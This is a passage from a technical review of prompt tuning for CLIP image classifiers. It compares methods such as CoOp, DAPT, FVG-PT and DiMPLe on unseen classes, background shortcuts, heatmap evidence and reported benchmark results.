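Here f_j is the embedding of image j, e_i is the text embedding of class i, and e_correct is the text embedding of the image's true class. The importance is 1 if the channel adds the same amount to the similarity with every class. With two classes, if the channel adds 0.003 to the similarity with the correct class and 0.001 to the other, the mean is 0.002 and the importance is 1.5.

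Zhang and colleagues computed the importance of each channel on FGVCAircraft and EuroSAT, separately for base and unseen classes. They compared CoOp with what they call an oracle, a prompt tuned on images from both groups of classes. Most channels were about equally important for the two groups with the oracle, but with CoOp the vast majority were less important for the unseen classes. They concluded that base-class knowledge had come to dominate the channels, displacing knowledge that both groups share.

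"Taken over" is a strong description, since only the text embeddings have changed. The measure also nearly restates accuracy, because a classifier that separates the unseen classes poorly will tend to have low importance values on them. It therefore shows where in the embedding the drop in accuracy appears, but not what the prompt learned. Either a channel that responds to grass or one that responds to petal shape could become important for the base classes.

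Their repair gives better evidence. During tuning they added a second classifier, which applies a learned scale and shift to each channel, followed by a linear layer. This classifier can absorb information specific to the base classes. For unseen classes, they discarded it and used only the learned prompt. Unseen accuracy rose from 69.77% to 71.82%, recovering nearly half of the 4.45 points that their CoOp had lost against the zero-shot classifier. This gain would be expected if tuning had fitted the prompt too closely to the base classes. But the second classifier also takes over part of the training loss, which weakens the training signal to the prompt, so some of the gain may resemble the effect of shorter training.

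### A hidden common cause

The paper with the MaPLe experiment on DTD explains overfitting with a causal diagram, a diagram of which variables influence which others. In it, CLIP's pre-training data supplies factors that matter for the task (for pet breeds, coat colour and ear shape) and factors that don't. Both kinds shape the image, but only the first determines the true label.

Prompt tuning is supposed to keep the relevant factors and drop the others. According to Zhang and colleagues, it keeps some wrong ones, including factors that matter for the base classes but not for the unseen ones. For example, ear shape may separate the base breeds well but be the same in every unseen breed. Such a factor is a confounder because it influences both the image and the prediction, creating a misleading link between them.

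This explanation includes background shortcuts as a special case, but it also allows for a prompt that does worse on unseen classes without having learned anything spurious about the base classes. For example, the prompt might emphasise ear shape, which is a legitimate feature of a cat.

Because nobody can observe the confounder, the researchers use the front-door adjustment, a formula from causal inference that works through an intermediate variable s. Here s stands for the task-relevant content of the image:

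```
P(y | do(x))  =  sum over s of  P(s | x)  ×  [ sum over x' of  P(y | x', s) × P(x') ]
```

The notation do(x) means setting the image to x by intervention rather than observing it, and x' ranges over the training images. The term in square brackets removes the confounder's influence by averaging over images other than the one being classified.

In their method, CDC, s is the set of text embeddings from several prompts, each tuned with a different kind of image alteration so that they learn different things. The researchers argue that the bracket then reduces to P(y | s), so the other images are no longer needed. The prediction becomes a vote among the prompts, weighted by the certainty of each one's prediction. This may well improve accuracy, but that would not show that a confounder caused the original drop in accuracy. The diagram is also an assumption, and an unobservable factor can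 stand for almost anything.

### Labels stored in the prompt

Marouf and colleagues treat the loss as a matter of information. They compare two prompts, θ and θ\*, from the same training procedure but with different regularisers (extra loss terms that restrain what the prompt learns). The regulariser for θ\* has a property they call class-permutation invariance, which means that its value stays the same if someone reorders the classes. The regulariser for θ lacks this property, so it treats some base classes as more important than others. Their theorem puts a lower limit on what that costs:

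```
A_unseen(θ*) − A_unseen(θ)   ≥   I(θ ; Y_base) / log2(number of unseen classes)
```

A_unseen is accuracy on unseen classes, as a fraction. I(θ ; Y_base) is the mutual information between the prompt and a randomly drawn base label, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. The more information the prompt contains about the base labels, the more unseen accuracy must fall. With 50 unseen classes, the logarithm is 5.64, so half a bit would lower unseen accuracy by at least 8.9 points.

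The proof treats the amount of information the prompt can hold as fixed, so if the base labels take up half a bit, half a bit less is left for the unseen ones. It then uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how accurate a guess can be given the information available, to show that this loss lowers the maximum possible accuracy on the unseen classes.

Marouf and colleagues list several idealised assumptions that the theorem needs. One of them, that the prompt θ\* uses its entire capacity for information about unseen classes, is very demanding. A label drawn from 50 classes contains at most 5.64 bits, so a prompt that contained only information about that label would have the same limit, and training could end in no more than about 50 equally likely prompts. A real CoOp prompt has 2,048 numbers and comes out differently for every sample of training images.

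The bound also doesn't directly apply to CoOp's loss, because it compares two regularisers and CoOp has none. The proof leaves out the label information that cross-entropy puts into both prompts, which is the most obvious way for a prompt to memorise labels.

The experiments in the same paper don't show the predicted penalty. Marouf and colleagues used a class-permutation-invariant baseline, a cosine regulariser that keeps each text embedding close to its zero-shot position. A version with unequal weights, which isn't invariant, had a harmonic mean 0.21 points higher than the baseline on Caltech101 and 0.22 higher on Flowers102. Another invariant regulariser was 0.40 points higher than the baseline on Caltech101 but 2.37 lower on Flowers102. They conclude that invariance alone doesn't guarantee good transfer to unseen classes.

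Their method is more informative about the cause than their theorem. It trains one prompt on the base classes and a second that is also pulled toward the zero-shot text embeddings, then blends their text embeddings into one classifier. On Flowers102, they varied the strength of the pull and used the best blend each time. With no pull, accuracy was 97.7% on the base classes and 65.3% on the unseen ones. With the strongest pull, it was 95.0% and 76.0%. The zero-shot classifier has 72.1% and 77.8%, so the strongest pull keeps most of the gain on the base classes and loses less than two points on the unseen ones.

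Most of the loss on that dataset therefore comes from text embeddings that moved further than the base classes required. This makes repair more promising, but it fits all four explanations, because an embedding that stays near its starting point has less room to encode backgrounds, ear shapes or memorised labels.

Marouf and colleagues also found that, at the end of training, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and the gradient of the pull pointed in opposing directions on all eight combinations of dataset and method they measured. This adds little, because training stops where the two gradients balance, so they must oppose each other there.

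### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would change only the backgrounds of the unseen-class test images. Suppose the zero-shot classifier has 74% accuracy on the original photographs and the tuned one has 70%. Putting each object on plain grey, using foreground masks, then lowers zero-shot accuracy to 71% because the pictures look odd. If tuned accuracy on the grey images is also 71%, the whole four-point loss came from the background. If it is 67%, the gap is unchanged and none of the loss came from the background.

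The experiment should compare the two losses in accuracy, not the two tuned accuracies, because the grey background affects both classifiers. It makes sense only for datasets with distinct objects, which excludes DTD, EuroSAT and SUN397. It should include prompts tuned for 10 passes and for 200, because those tuned for 10 have little loss left to explain.

A second step would test whether the prompt specialises to the base classes. One prompt could learn from 10 classes with 64 images each and another from 80 classes with 8 images each, so that both see 640 images. If the accuracy loss comes from features that separate only a few classes, the second prompt should do better on unseen ones. The rerun scores are weak evidence for this, since ImageNet, with 500 base classes, has no loss and EuroSAT, with five, has the largest. But OxfordPets has few classes and almost no loss, and these datasets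 differ in many other ways.

This second step would still not distinguish taken-over channels from memorised labels, because both accounts predict the same result. The two accounts probably describe the same process. The causal account makes no definite prediction in either step until someone specifies the hidden factor.

### Altered versions of ImageNet

Under domain shift the classes stay the same, so a prompt can't fail by being too specific to the base classes. Zhou and colleagues ran the standard ImageNet test on both CoOp and CoCoOp.

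| Test set | Zero-shot | CoOp | CoCoOp | CoOp minus zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.73 | 71.51 | 71.02 | +4.78 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 60.83 | 64.20 | 64.07 | +3.37 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.15 | 47.99 | 48.75 | +1.84 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 47.77 | 49.71 | 50.63 | +1.94 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 73.96 | 75.21 | 76.18 | +1.25 |

CoOp is more accurate than the zero-shot classifier on every set, but its gain averages 2.1 points on the altered versions of ImageNet, compared with 4.8 on the original. As a share of the gain on the original, the gain on the altered versions ranges from 26% on ImageNet-R to 70% on ImageNetV2.

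Zhou and colleagues concluded in the original CoOp paper that learned prompts were more robust than hand-written ones. They are more robust in absolute accuracy, but the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on sketches grew from 20.6 points with hand-written prompts to 23.5 with learned ones. Part of what the prompt learned from the 16,000 training photographs is useful only for similar photographs.

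That part could include backgrounds, but these datasets are poorly suited to testing this because sketches and renditions change the style of the whole image, not just the background. A prompt that had learned that gulls are white would lose its gain on sketches, and so would one that had learned that gulls are found near the sea. Even on ImageNet-A, the closest of the four to a test of shortcuts, CoOp gains about as much as it does on sketches.

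So a method can score higher on these four sets without relying less on backgrounds. A method that does rely less on backgrounds could still score little higher, because none of the sets puts familiar objects in unusual places while keeping everything else the same.

### Other datasets and other surroundings

Zhou and colleagues also applied the context learned on ImageNet to the ten other datasets, using each dataset's own class names. CoOp averaged 63.88% and CoCoOp 65.74%. The FVG-PT rerun of CoOp reached 64.57%. Neither comparison includes a zero-shot score, but one can be estimated from the test with all classes on a single list, where the zero-shot average was 65.22% over 11 datasets. If ImageNet contributed its usual 66.73%, the other ten averaged 65.07%.

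By that estimate, CoOp is worse than the zero-shot classifier by 1.2 points in the original run and 0.5 in the rerun, while CoCoOp is better by 0.7. CoOp's loss is small, and the comparison puts CoOp at a disadvantage because the zero-shot classifier uses a prompt written for each dataset, while CoOp uses a single context learned only from ImageNet.

One test in the CoCoOp paper, DOSCO-2k, does change the surroundings. It consists of seven datasets, covering aircraft, cars, pets and actions among others. A neural network trained to recognise places sorted the photographs by setting, so the test images come from settings absent from the training images. Each dataset has 1,600 training images and 400 for choosing which version of the prompt to keep.

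| Image encoder | Zero-shot | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.9 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.9 | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 62.8 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.2 | 73.3 | 72.7 |

CoOp beat the zero-shot classifier in 27 of the 28 combinations of encoder and dataset, and trailed by 0.2 points in the other, ResNet-50 on pets. On actions, where the setting might be expected to matter most, it gained between 8.6 and 13.2 points. So with these training images, any harm in new places from what the prompt learned about the surroundings was smaller than the benefit from the rest of what it learned.

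CoOp's gain on DOSCO-2k doesn't conflict with the collapse on CelebA, which appeared only in the worst group, because the DOSCO-2k results are average accuracies over all the new settings. Those averages could also hide losses in a few classes. Without scores for the familiar settings, it is unclear how much of CoOp's gain disappeared under the shift.

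## Steering the classifier to the object with masks

If prompt tuning fails because the classifier relies on the background, one remedy is to mark the object's pixels during tuning. DAPT and FVG-PT do this with foreground masks. They use the masks only during tuning, unlike methods that apply masks at inference. Both raise accuracy on the base classes, but the components that favour the object reduce accuracy on unseen classes, and other components of each method have to compensate.

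### Cutting each image in two

In *Decouple before Align*, Zhang and colleagues address a mismatch they call information asymmetry. A photograph of a duck also shows the water, reeds and sky, but the text "a photo of a duck" names only the duck. Their method, DAPT, therefore splits the image before matching it with text.

A mask gives each pixel of the object the value 1 and every other pixel 0. Multiplying the image by the mask blacks out the background, and multiplying by the inverted mask blacks out the object. DAPT-G makes its masks with Grad-CAM. On every pass through the training images, it computes a heatmap for the correct class, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and keeps the pixels above 0.5. DAPT-S uses SEEM, a segmentation model that outlines whatever a text describes. SEEM's masks are more complete than Grad-CAM's, but they can be wrong, for example on satellite images.

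DAPT adds three terms to the usual cross-entropy loss:

1. Foreground alignment is a second cross-entropy loss, which matches the cut-out object with the class names.
2. Background alignment matches the background image with one of 25 background names, such as "grass", "river" and "keyboard". Nobody labels the backgrounds by hand. Zero-shot CLIP picks the closest name for each one.
3. The triplet loss pulls the embedding of the whole image toward that of the object and pushes it away from that of the background.

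The triplet loss for one image is

```
L_triplet  =  max( 0,  |f - f_object|  -  |f - f_background|  +  5 )
```

where f is the embedding of the whole image, the other two vectors are the embeddings of its parts, and |...| adds up the absolute differences between two vectors. If f is at distance 12 from the object and 14 from the background, the loss is 3. It reaches zero once the background is at least 5 further away than the object.

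The triplet loss contains no text embeddings, so only prompts inside the image encoder can lower it. Zhang and colleagues built the main version of DAPT on MaPLe, which has prompts in both encoders, and left this loss out when they applied DAPT to CoOp.

Background alignment doesn't train the classifier to ignore backgrounds. It compares a picture of water with 25 background names but never with "waterbird", so it doesn't penalise a high similarity between water and "waterbird".

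### What DAPT gains, and from which part

Zhang and colleagues ran the usual test on 11 datasets with 16 images per class. PromptSRC, in the last two rows, also puts prompts in both encoders and adds losses that keep the tuned model close to zero-shot CLIP.

| Method | Base classes | Unseen classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaPLe | 82.28 | 75.14 | 78.55 |
| DAPT-G (Grad-CAM masks) | 83.13 | 74.14 | 78.38 |
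| DAPT-S (SEEM masks) | 83.95 | 75.23 | 79.35 |
| PromptSRC | 84.26 | 76.10 | 79.97 |
| PromptSRC with DAPT-S | 86.11 | 77.05 | 81.32 |

Compared with MaPLe, the better masks add 1.7 points on the base classes and 0.1 on the unseen ones. The coarser Grad-CAM masks lower the score on the unseen classes by a point.

DAPT-S beats MaPLe by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the ImageNet variants made of new photographs, sketches and renditions. ImageNet-A is the variant most closely connected to shortcuts, so a classifier that had stopped relying on backgrounds would be most likely to improve there. However, DAPT-S scores 49.41% on it, compared with 50.90% for MaPLe and slightly below CoOp, and DAPT-G scores 47.97%.

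The losses have clearly different effects when added one at a time. Changes are averaged over ImageNet and StanfordCars, relative to the same prompts tuned without DAPT.

| Added to the loss | Base classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| foreground alignment | +1.46 | −1.28 |
| triplet loss | +1.81 | −1.21 |
| both of these | +3.31 | −2.24 |
| background alignment | +0.23 | +1.60 |
| all three | +2.37 | +0.06 |

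The two losses that favour the object help on the base classes but hurt on the unseen ones. Background alignment hurts on the base classes but helps on the unseen ones, where it works best on its own. Its benefit also grows with the number of background names, with unseen accuracy rising from 72.17% with five names to 73.87% with 25.

Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberately damaged masks. Without masks, accuracy on these two datasets was 72.71% with 16 images per class, and SEEM masks raised it to 75.22%. Erasing 70% of the object from each mask lowered accuracy to 73.97%, which kept half the gain. They present this as robustness to poor masks. It also suggests that part of the gain comes from training on partly blanked images, which can reduce overfitting regardless of what the blanked part shows. With Grad-CAM masks, erasing just 30% of the object lowered accuracy to 72.41%, below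 the result without masks.

On CoOp, foreground and background alignment together raised base accuracy by 1.35 points and unseen accuracy by 0.92.

### Trusting some masks more than others

In Foreground View-Guided Prompt Tuning (FVG-PT), Li and colleagues freeze an already tuned prompt, such as CoOp's, and train small networks on top of it.

One of these networks gives each mask a trust score r between 0 and 1. The frozen classifier processes both the whole image and the SEEM cut-out, and the mask is labelled reliable if the cut-out gives the lower cross-entropy loss. The network learns to predict this label from three numbers: how much more confident the classifier is on the cut-out, how similar the two sets of probabilities are, and how much of the image the object fills.

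A mask is "reliable" here if removing the background made the correct class more probable. Even a perfect outline of a bird would count as unreliable if CLIP recognises the bird mainly by the water around it.

The trust score controls a distillation loss, which trains one classifier to reproduce the probabilities of another. The classifier in training has an adapter after each frozen encoder, a small network that adds a correction to the embedding. Its distillation loss is

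```
L_dist  =  r × KL(p_cutout ‖ p_adapted)  +  (1 - r) × KL(p_whole ‖ p_adapted)
```

Here p_cutout and p_whole are the frozen classifier's probabilities for the two versions of the image, and p_adapted is the adapted classifier's probabilities for the whole image. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The loss is lowest when p_adapted equals the average of p_cutout and p_whole, weighted by r and 1 − r. If r is 0.8 and the frozen classifier gives the correct class 90% on the cut-out and 60% on the whole image, that average is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%, or 84%. Training minimizes ordinary cross-entropy plus 10 times this loss.

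The adapters serve only the base classes. For unseen classes, a separate branch mixes the scores of the original prompt with those of zero-shot CLIP:

```
score of class i  =  (1 - b) × tuned score  +  b × zero-shot score
```

Another small network sets b for each image, based on how certain the two classifiers are and how closely they agree. Users of FVG-PT must therefore know whether an image shows a base class or an unseen one, which is the assumption *DeCoOp* objects to.

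### Where FVG-PT's gain comes from

FVG-PT raises CoOp's accuracy from 80.94% to 82.40% on base classes and from 70.03% to 73.62% on unseen classes, which is still 0.6 points below the zero-shot classifier. Li and colleagues tested FVG-PT's components separately.

| Parts added to CoOp | Base classes | Unseen classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80.94 | 70.03 | 75.09 |
| adapters with distillation, no trust score | 81.04 | 63.14 | 70.98 |
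| adapters with distillation and trust score | 82.40 | 63.45 | 71.69 |
| separate branch only | 80.94 | 73.62 | 77.11 |
| separate branch, adapters without distillation | 81.56 | 73.62 | 77.38 |
| everything | 82.40 | 73.62 | 77.76 |

In FVG-PT, foreground guidance without the separate branch lowers accuracy on unseen classes by 6.9 points. Every version with the branch scores 73.62% on those classes because the branch bypasses the adapters, so the foreground guidance contributes nothing there. Mixing zero-shot scores back in accounts for 2.02 of the 2.67 points gained in harmonic mean. The pattern is similar with a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, where FVG-PT adds 5.3 points on unseen classes and only 0.6 on base classes.

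The masks help a little on the base classes. Adapters without distillation account for 0.62 points of the 1.46-point gain, and distillation with the trust score accounts for the other 0.84. Distilling toward every mask, good or bad, is worse than no distillation (81.04% compared with 81.56%).

Even this gain depends on training FVG-PT for longer on EuroSAT. With the usual 10 passes through the training images, its base accuracy there was 72.62%, against CoOp's 88.43%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset, since the adapters have about 60,000 parameters and EuroSAT supplies only 80 training images. Doubling the passes to 20 raised accuracy to 89.76%, and they used that figure in the main results beside a CoOp score from 10 passes. With 10 passes on every dataset, FVG-PT's average base accuracy would be 80.84%, just below CoOp's.

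Li and colleagues also added FVG-PT to PromptSRC and two other prompt tuning methods, and the harmonic mean rose by 0.65 to 1.22 points. As of March 2026, they had released their masks but not the code that trains FVG-PT.

### Why favouring the object hurts on unseen classes

Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the classifier focusing too much on the object and losing the common-sense knowledge that backgrounds contain. DAPT's results are consistent with this explanation, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tuned model still responds to roadside trees next to a car or the sky behind an aeroplane.

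*Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that image classifiers can make accurate predictions from backgrounds alone. Because the unseen classes also appear in their usual surroundings, a classifier that ignores the background loses evidence that is right most of the time. It gains only on the few test images where the background is misleading.

But for FVG-PT, overfitting to the base classes could produce the same drop, because the adapters have far more parameters than CoOp's context vectors. Testing on unseen classes with adapters trained without distillation would separate the two explanations, but the ablation doesn't include this test. The trust score reduces the pull toward cut-outs that make the correct class less probable, but it recovers only 0.3 of the 6.9 lost points. This small gain hints that too much attention to the object isn't the main cause.

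The benefit of DAPT's background alignment also has two possible explanations. The alignment may preserve knowledge about scenery, or it may make the prompts work with 25 more names, so that they fit the base class names less closely.

Masks can also be used to vary the background instead of removing it. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a method that cuts out objects, fills the holes in the backgrounds with a generative model, and pastes the objects onto other backgrounds at random to train a classifier. The background then no longer predicts the label in the training images. As with balanced groups in the two-cue example, this removes the shortcut but also the benefit of using the background on ordinary photographs.

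### What a heatmap can show

The diagnosis behind both DAPT and FVG-PT is based on Grad-CAM heatmaps. Li and colleagues describe the highlighted backgrounds as a shift in the visual encoder's attention, but CoOp can't cause such a shift because it leaves that encoder unchanged.

The heatmap can still change, because Grad-CAM multiplies the features of each patch by the gradient of a class score, and that score depends on the text embedding. For CoOp, the calculation reduces to

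```
heat of patch j for class i  =  max( 0,  w_i · h_j )
```

where w_i is the text embedding and h_j is a vector that depends only on the image. Tuning that changes w_i by Δw changes the heat, before the cut at zero, by Δw · h_j. If the water lights up more after tuning, the score of "waterbird" has become more sensitive to the water patches. The heatmap is therefore evidence about the text embeddings and not about where the encoder looks.

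FVG-PT's adapters can't change the encoder's attention either, because they receive the image embedding after the encoder has condensed all the patches into one vector. MaPLe's prompts can change it because they are inside the image encoder.

The heatmaps of untuned CLIP are also a poor baseline. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* that CLIP's maps tend to highlight the background more than the object. This held for ResNets and vision transformers, and for Grad-CAM among other methods. They traced the problem to attention layers that link patches whose content is unrelated. The maps also had stray highlights elsewhere, which looked much the same when the class name was replaced with an empty text, so these did not depend on the class. The team moved the highlights onto the object by adding a second path to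 the calculation, with no training and no change to CLIP's original path. The same model can therefore yield a background map or an object map, depending on the calculation.

A highlighted background patch may hold information about the whole image instead of the background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reports that large vision transformers reuse some patches this way and discard their local information. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds that these patches arise in areas with little detail and draw excess attention. If this happens in the CLIP model being tuned, a highlighted patch of empty sky could hold information about the bird.

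Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that have no effect on the model's output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) cut a convolutional network's connections to the lower part of its feature maps and trained it, so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect its output. Grad-CAM still highlighted pixels there, because the standard method gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, even where that map does not affect the output. DAPT's formula multiplies every patch by its own gradient, so this flaw may not affect DAPT's masks. On CLIP's ResNet-50, *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) found Grad-CAM noisier in the background than a method designed for CLIP.

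*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that certain heatmap methods produce pictures that don't depend on the model or its training data, which makes judging them by eye misleading. Grad-CAM passes the paper's checks, so its maps do depend on the model, but they may still miss the pixels that matter. *Concept Regions Matter* revealed ImageNet images bit by bit, starting with the pixels that each method ranked highest, and measured the area under CLIP's accuracy curve, where higher is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.27 and the paper's own cluster method scored 0.42.

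### Foreground shift and accuracy

Li and colleagues also measure the shift with a foreground shift index, defined for each image as KL(p_whole ‖ p_cutout). They used this index for their earlier finding that removing the background changes CoOp's predictions less than zero-shot CLIP's. Adding FVG-PT to CoOp lowered the index further and raised base accuracy again on both datasets, and they concluded that correcting the shift leads to higher accuracy.

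CoOp's lower index fits poorly with the paper's main claim that tuning failures result from a move away from the object. FVG-PT's index is lower still, as expected, because its distillation loss trains the classifier to match its predictions on the cut-outs.

The index can also fall when reliance on the background stays the same. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 60% on the whole image and 75% on the cut-out. The index is 0.054, and the background lowers the correct class's lead (the difference between the two scores passed to the softmax) by 0.69. If tuning improves the text embeddings and adds 2 to the lead for both versions of the image, the probabilities rise to 91.7% and 95.7%, and the index drops to 0.015. The classifier is more accurate and looks far more focused on the object, but the background still lowers the lead by 0.69.

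Results from three models on two datasets can't establish whether a lower index raises accuracy or is only correlated with it. A causal test has to change the background and keep everything else the same.

*Noise or Signal* introduced such a test with ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories. One version pastes each object onto a background from another image in the same category, and another pastes it onto a random background. The difference in accuracy measures how much a model relies on the background. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the effects of editing damage largely cancel out. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares the two versions image by image, keeping only pairs with the same object in the same place and at the same size.

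Running CoOp with and without FVG-PT on these pairs would test the diagnosis. For example, if CoOp scores 90% on matching backgrounds and 80% on random ones, FVG-PT scores of 91% and 86% would halve the gap and show that the method reduces reliance on backgrounds. Scores of 92% and 82% would leave the gap unchanged, so the improvement would have some other cause.

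## Separating stable from spurious features: CoOPood, DiMPLe and related methods

CoOPood and DiMPLe split the embedding into a stable part, meant for the features that define the class, and a spurious part, meant for the features that merely accompany the class in the training images. Unlike DAPT and FVG-PT, they don't need a mask that marks the object in each training image. They don't have background labels either, so the training loss determines which features go into each part.

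### Splitting the image embedding, then the text embedding

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amend to Alignment* that tuned prompts fail on new kinds of images because tuning has aligned their text embeddings with spurious image features. Their method, CoOPood, passes the image embedding through two small matrices, called projection layers, to produce one vector meant to contain the stable features and another meant to contain the spurious ones. Training pulls the class's text embedding toward the stable vector and away from the spurious one. The researchers report that CoOPood outperformed the best earlier methods on several datasets of shifted images and can be added to other kinds of prompt tuning.

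In *DiMPLe* (2025), Rahman, Yaqub and Mahapatra argue that text embeddings also contain spurious content. The tuned embedding of "waterbird" may partly represent water, yet CoOPood compares that whole embedding with the stable part of the image. DiMPLe therefore splits the text embedding as well, using two more projections. It compares stable image parts only with stable text parts, and likewise for the spurious parts. Its prompts follow MaPLe's design.

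The loss has three terms:

```
L  =  L_stable  +  α × L_uniform  +  β × L_dependence
```

1. L_stable is ordinary cross-entropy, computed from the similarity between the stable image part and the stable text part of each class.
2. L_uniform computes class probabilities from the spurious parts and penalises any difference from a uniform prediction. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction costs nothing and a 90/10 prediction costs 0.37. (Other methods apply the same penalty to texts that describe only a background.)
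3. L_dependence is large when the stable and spurious parts contain the same information.

For the third term, DiMPLe uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares examples in pairs. The criterion is large if images with similar stable parts also tend to have similar spurious parts, and close to zero if the two similarities are unrelated. DiMPLe applies it given the class, because bill shape and water backgrounds are correlated across the whole dataset simply because both are correlated with the label. Among waterbirds alone, bill shape is only weakly related to the background.

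This term is probably weaker than it looks. Each class has only one text embedding at any moment, so within a class the two text parts are constant and therefore independent. The true value of the text half of L_dependence is thus zero for every possible split, and any effect it has must come from errors in the estimate. On the image side, Rahman and colleagues train with batches of four. With 500 base classes from ImageNet and 16 images per class, only about 1% of such batches contain two images of the same class. If the method estimates the criterion one batch at a time, it rarely has such a pair to compare.

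### DiMPLe against untuned CLIP

Rahman and colleagues tuned DiMPLe on ImageNet and tested it on the four altered versions. They also reran CoOPood.

| Test set | Zero-shot | CoOPood, rerun | DiMPLe | DiMPLe minus zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.73 | 38.70 | 69.73 | +3.00 |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.83 | 34.53 | 61.20 | +0.37 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.15 | 24.13 | 45.67 | −0.48 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.77 | 25.50 | 44.07 | −3.70 |
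| ImageNet-R | 73.96 | 27.77 | 73.87 | −0.09 |

DiMPLe trails the zero-shot classifier on three of the four altered sets. The gap is trivial on renditions and small on sketches, but it is 3.7 points on ImageNet-A, the set most closely connected to shortcuts. CoOp, which does not try to separate stable from spurious features, beats the zero-shot classifier on all four.

MaPLe is a better baseline for DiMPLe than CoOp, because DiMPLe is roughly MaPLe with a split between stable and spurious features added. Rahman and colleagues don't compare DiMPLe with MaPLe. In the DAPT paper's runs, which also used 16 images per class, MaPLe averaged 82.28% on base classes and 75.14% on unseen ones, while DiMPLe averaged 76.09% and 73.35%. On ImageNet-A, MaPLe scored 6.8 points higher. The two sets of scores come from different research groups, but they provide no evidence that the split helps, and the base-class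 gap is too large to dismiss as noise.

### How much the CoOPood rerun can tell us

The DiMPLe paper reports a gain over CoOPood of 15.27 points on base classes and 44.31 on unseen ones, but these gains depend on a rerun of CoOPood that looks broken. On Caltech101, the rerun has 26.1% accuracy on the base classes, which it was tuned on, while zero-shot CLIP has 96.84%. Avoiding shortcuts might lower accuracy on familiar images by a few points, but it is unlikely to lower it by 70.

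The rerun is also erratic. It beats zero-shot CLIP on the base classes of StanfordCars (76.67% against 63.37%) and EuroSAT (85.7% against 56.48%). Rahman and colleagues then added image prompts to CoOPood. Average base accuracy was 62.72% when the image prompts were computed from the text prompts and 25.99% when they were independent. For DiMPLe, the same choice changed the average by less than a percentage point. These results suggest that training failed on some datasets, perhaps because the settings didn't suit CoOPood.

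The paper also describes CoOPood inconsistently. Its appendix covers the two projections, but its review of earlier work describes CoOPood as training on simulated out-of-distribution images, a step Zhang and colleagues don't mention in their own summary.

A 44-point gain over the rerun is therefore almost no evidence about whether splitting the text embedding helps. The comparison with zero-shot CLIP is more trustworthy, because the zero-shot scores exactly match those in other papers. The original claims for CoOPood come from its developers and still need a successful outside replication.

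CelebA is the only dataset on which the DiMPLe paper reports worst-group accuracy. The CoOPood rerun scored 31.11% on the worst group and 78.10% on average, while DiMPLe scored 70.0% and 87.36%. A classifier with a strong gender shortcut should do well on average and badly on blond men, as CoOp did. The rerun did badly on both, which again points to failed training. Rahman and colleagues also give the wrong group sizes, listing non-blond women as 3.9% of the images when the true share is 44%. The worst-group scores do fit CelebA, since 56 and 126 correct answers on its 180 test images of blond men give 31.11% and 70.0%. The paper reports no zero-shot or MaPLe result on CelebA, so DiMPLe's 70.0% could be a gain or a loss relative to those baselines.

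### What makes a feature count as spurious

A more basic problem, even with a well-trained split, is that nothing in DiMPLe's loss refers to backgrounds. In the two-cue example, the bird gives the correct label in 90% of training images and the background does so in 95%. To show the consequences, the table compares three ways of dividing these cues between the two parts.

| Stable part contains | Spurious part contains | Cross-entropy on the stable part | Accuracy when backgrounds are random |
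|---|---|---|---|
| bird | background | 0.325 | 90% |
| background | bird | 0.199 | 50% |
| bird and background | nothing | 0.119 | 50% |

The other two terms can be zero in every row. L_uniform is zero whenever the spurious text parts are identical for both classes, whatever the spurious image part contains. L_dependence is zero because the cues are independent given the label, and an empty part is independent of everything. So only the cross-entropy differs between the three solutions. It is highest for the intended split, so training that reached the minimum would put the water in the "stable" part.

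A real run might do better than this. Tuning starts from CLIP's own text embeddings, in which "waterbird" presumably has more to do with birds than with water, and it lasts only five passes through the images. If the bird completely determines the label, the stable part can also reach zero loss without the background. Even then, the loss doesn't favour the intended split, though it no longer penalizes it.

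Rahman and colleagues also tried putting the difference into words, in a version of DiMPLe that starts from two prompts, one about "core and invariant features" of the class and the other about "features that keep changing". Average accuracy was about the same on base classes (76.34%) but dropped from 73.35% to 69.75% on unseen classes. Captions rarely call a feature invariant, so CLIP may not have learned much about what the phrase refers to.

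The paper also plots the stable and spurious parts, which form separate clusters. Two different matrices usually map the same vector to different points, so separate clusters would appear even if the spurious part contained no background information.

### Extra assumptions

Methods that find spurious features without background labels must rely on some other assumption. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* relies on the class names. It removes the class directions from an image embedding and treats the remainder as possibly spurious.

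Another common assumption is that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real features. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, turn this into a search procedure:

1. They train a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, to rebuild each training image from a short list of learned tokens. Ideally each token encodes one recognisable feature.
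2. They train a linear classifier to predict the class from these tokens, with no protection against shortcuts.
3. Within each class, they keep the images that the classifier gets right most confidently, and average each token over them.
4. They score each token by how strongly its average pushes the classifier toward one class or the other. The tokens with the highest scores in both classes count as spurious, and give every image a guessed background label.

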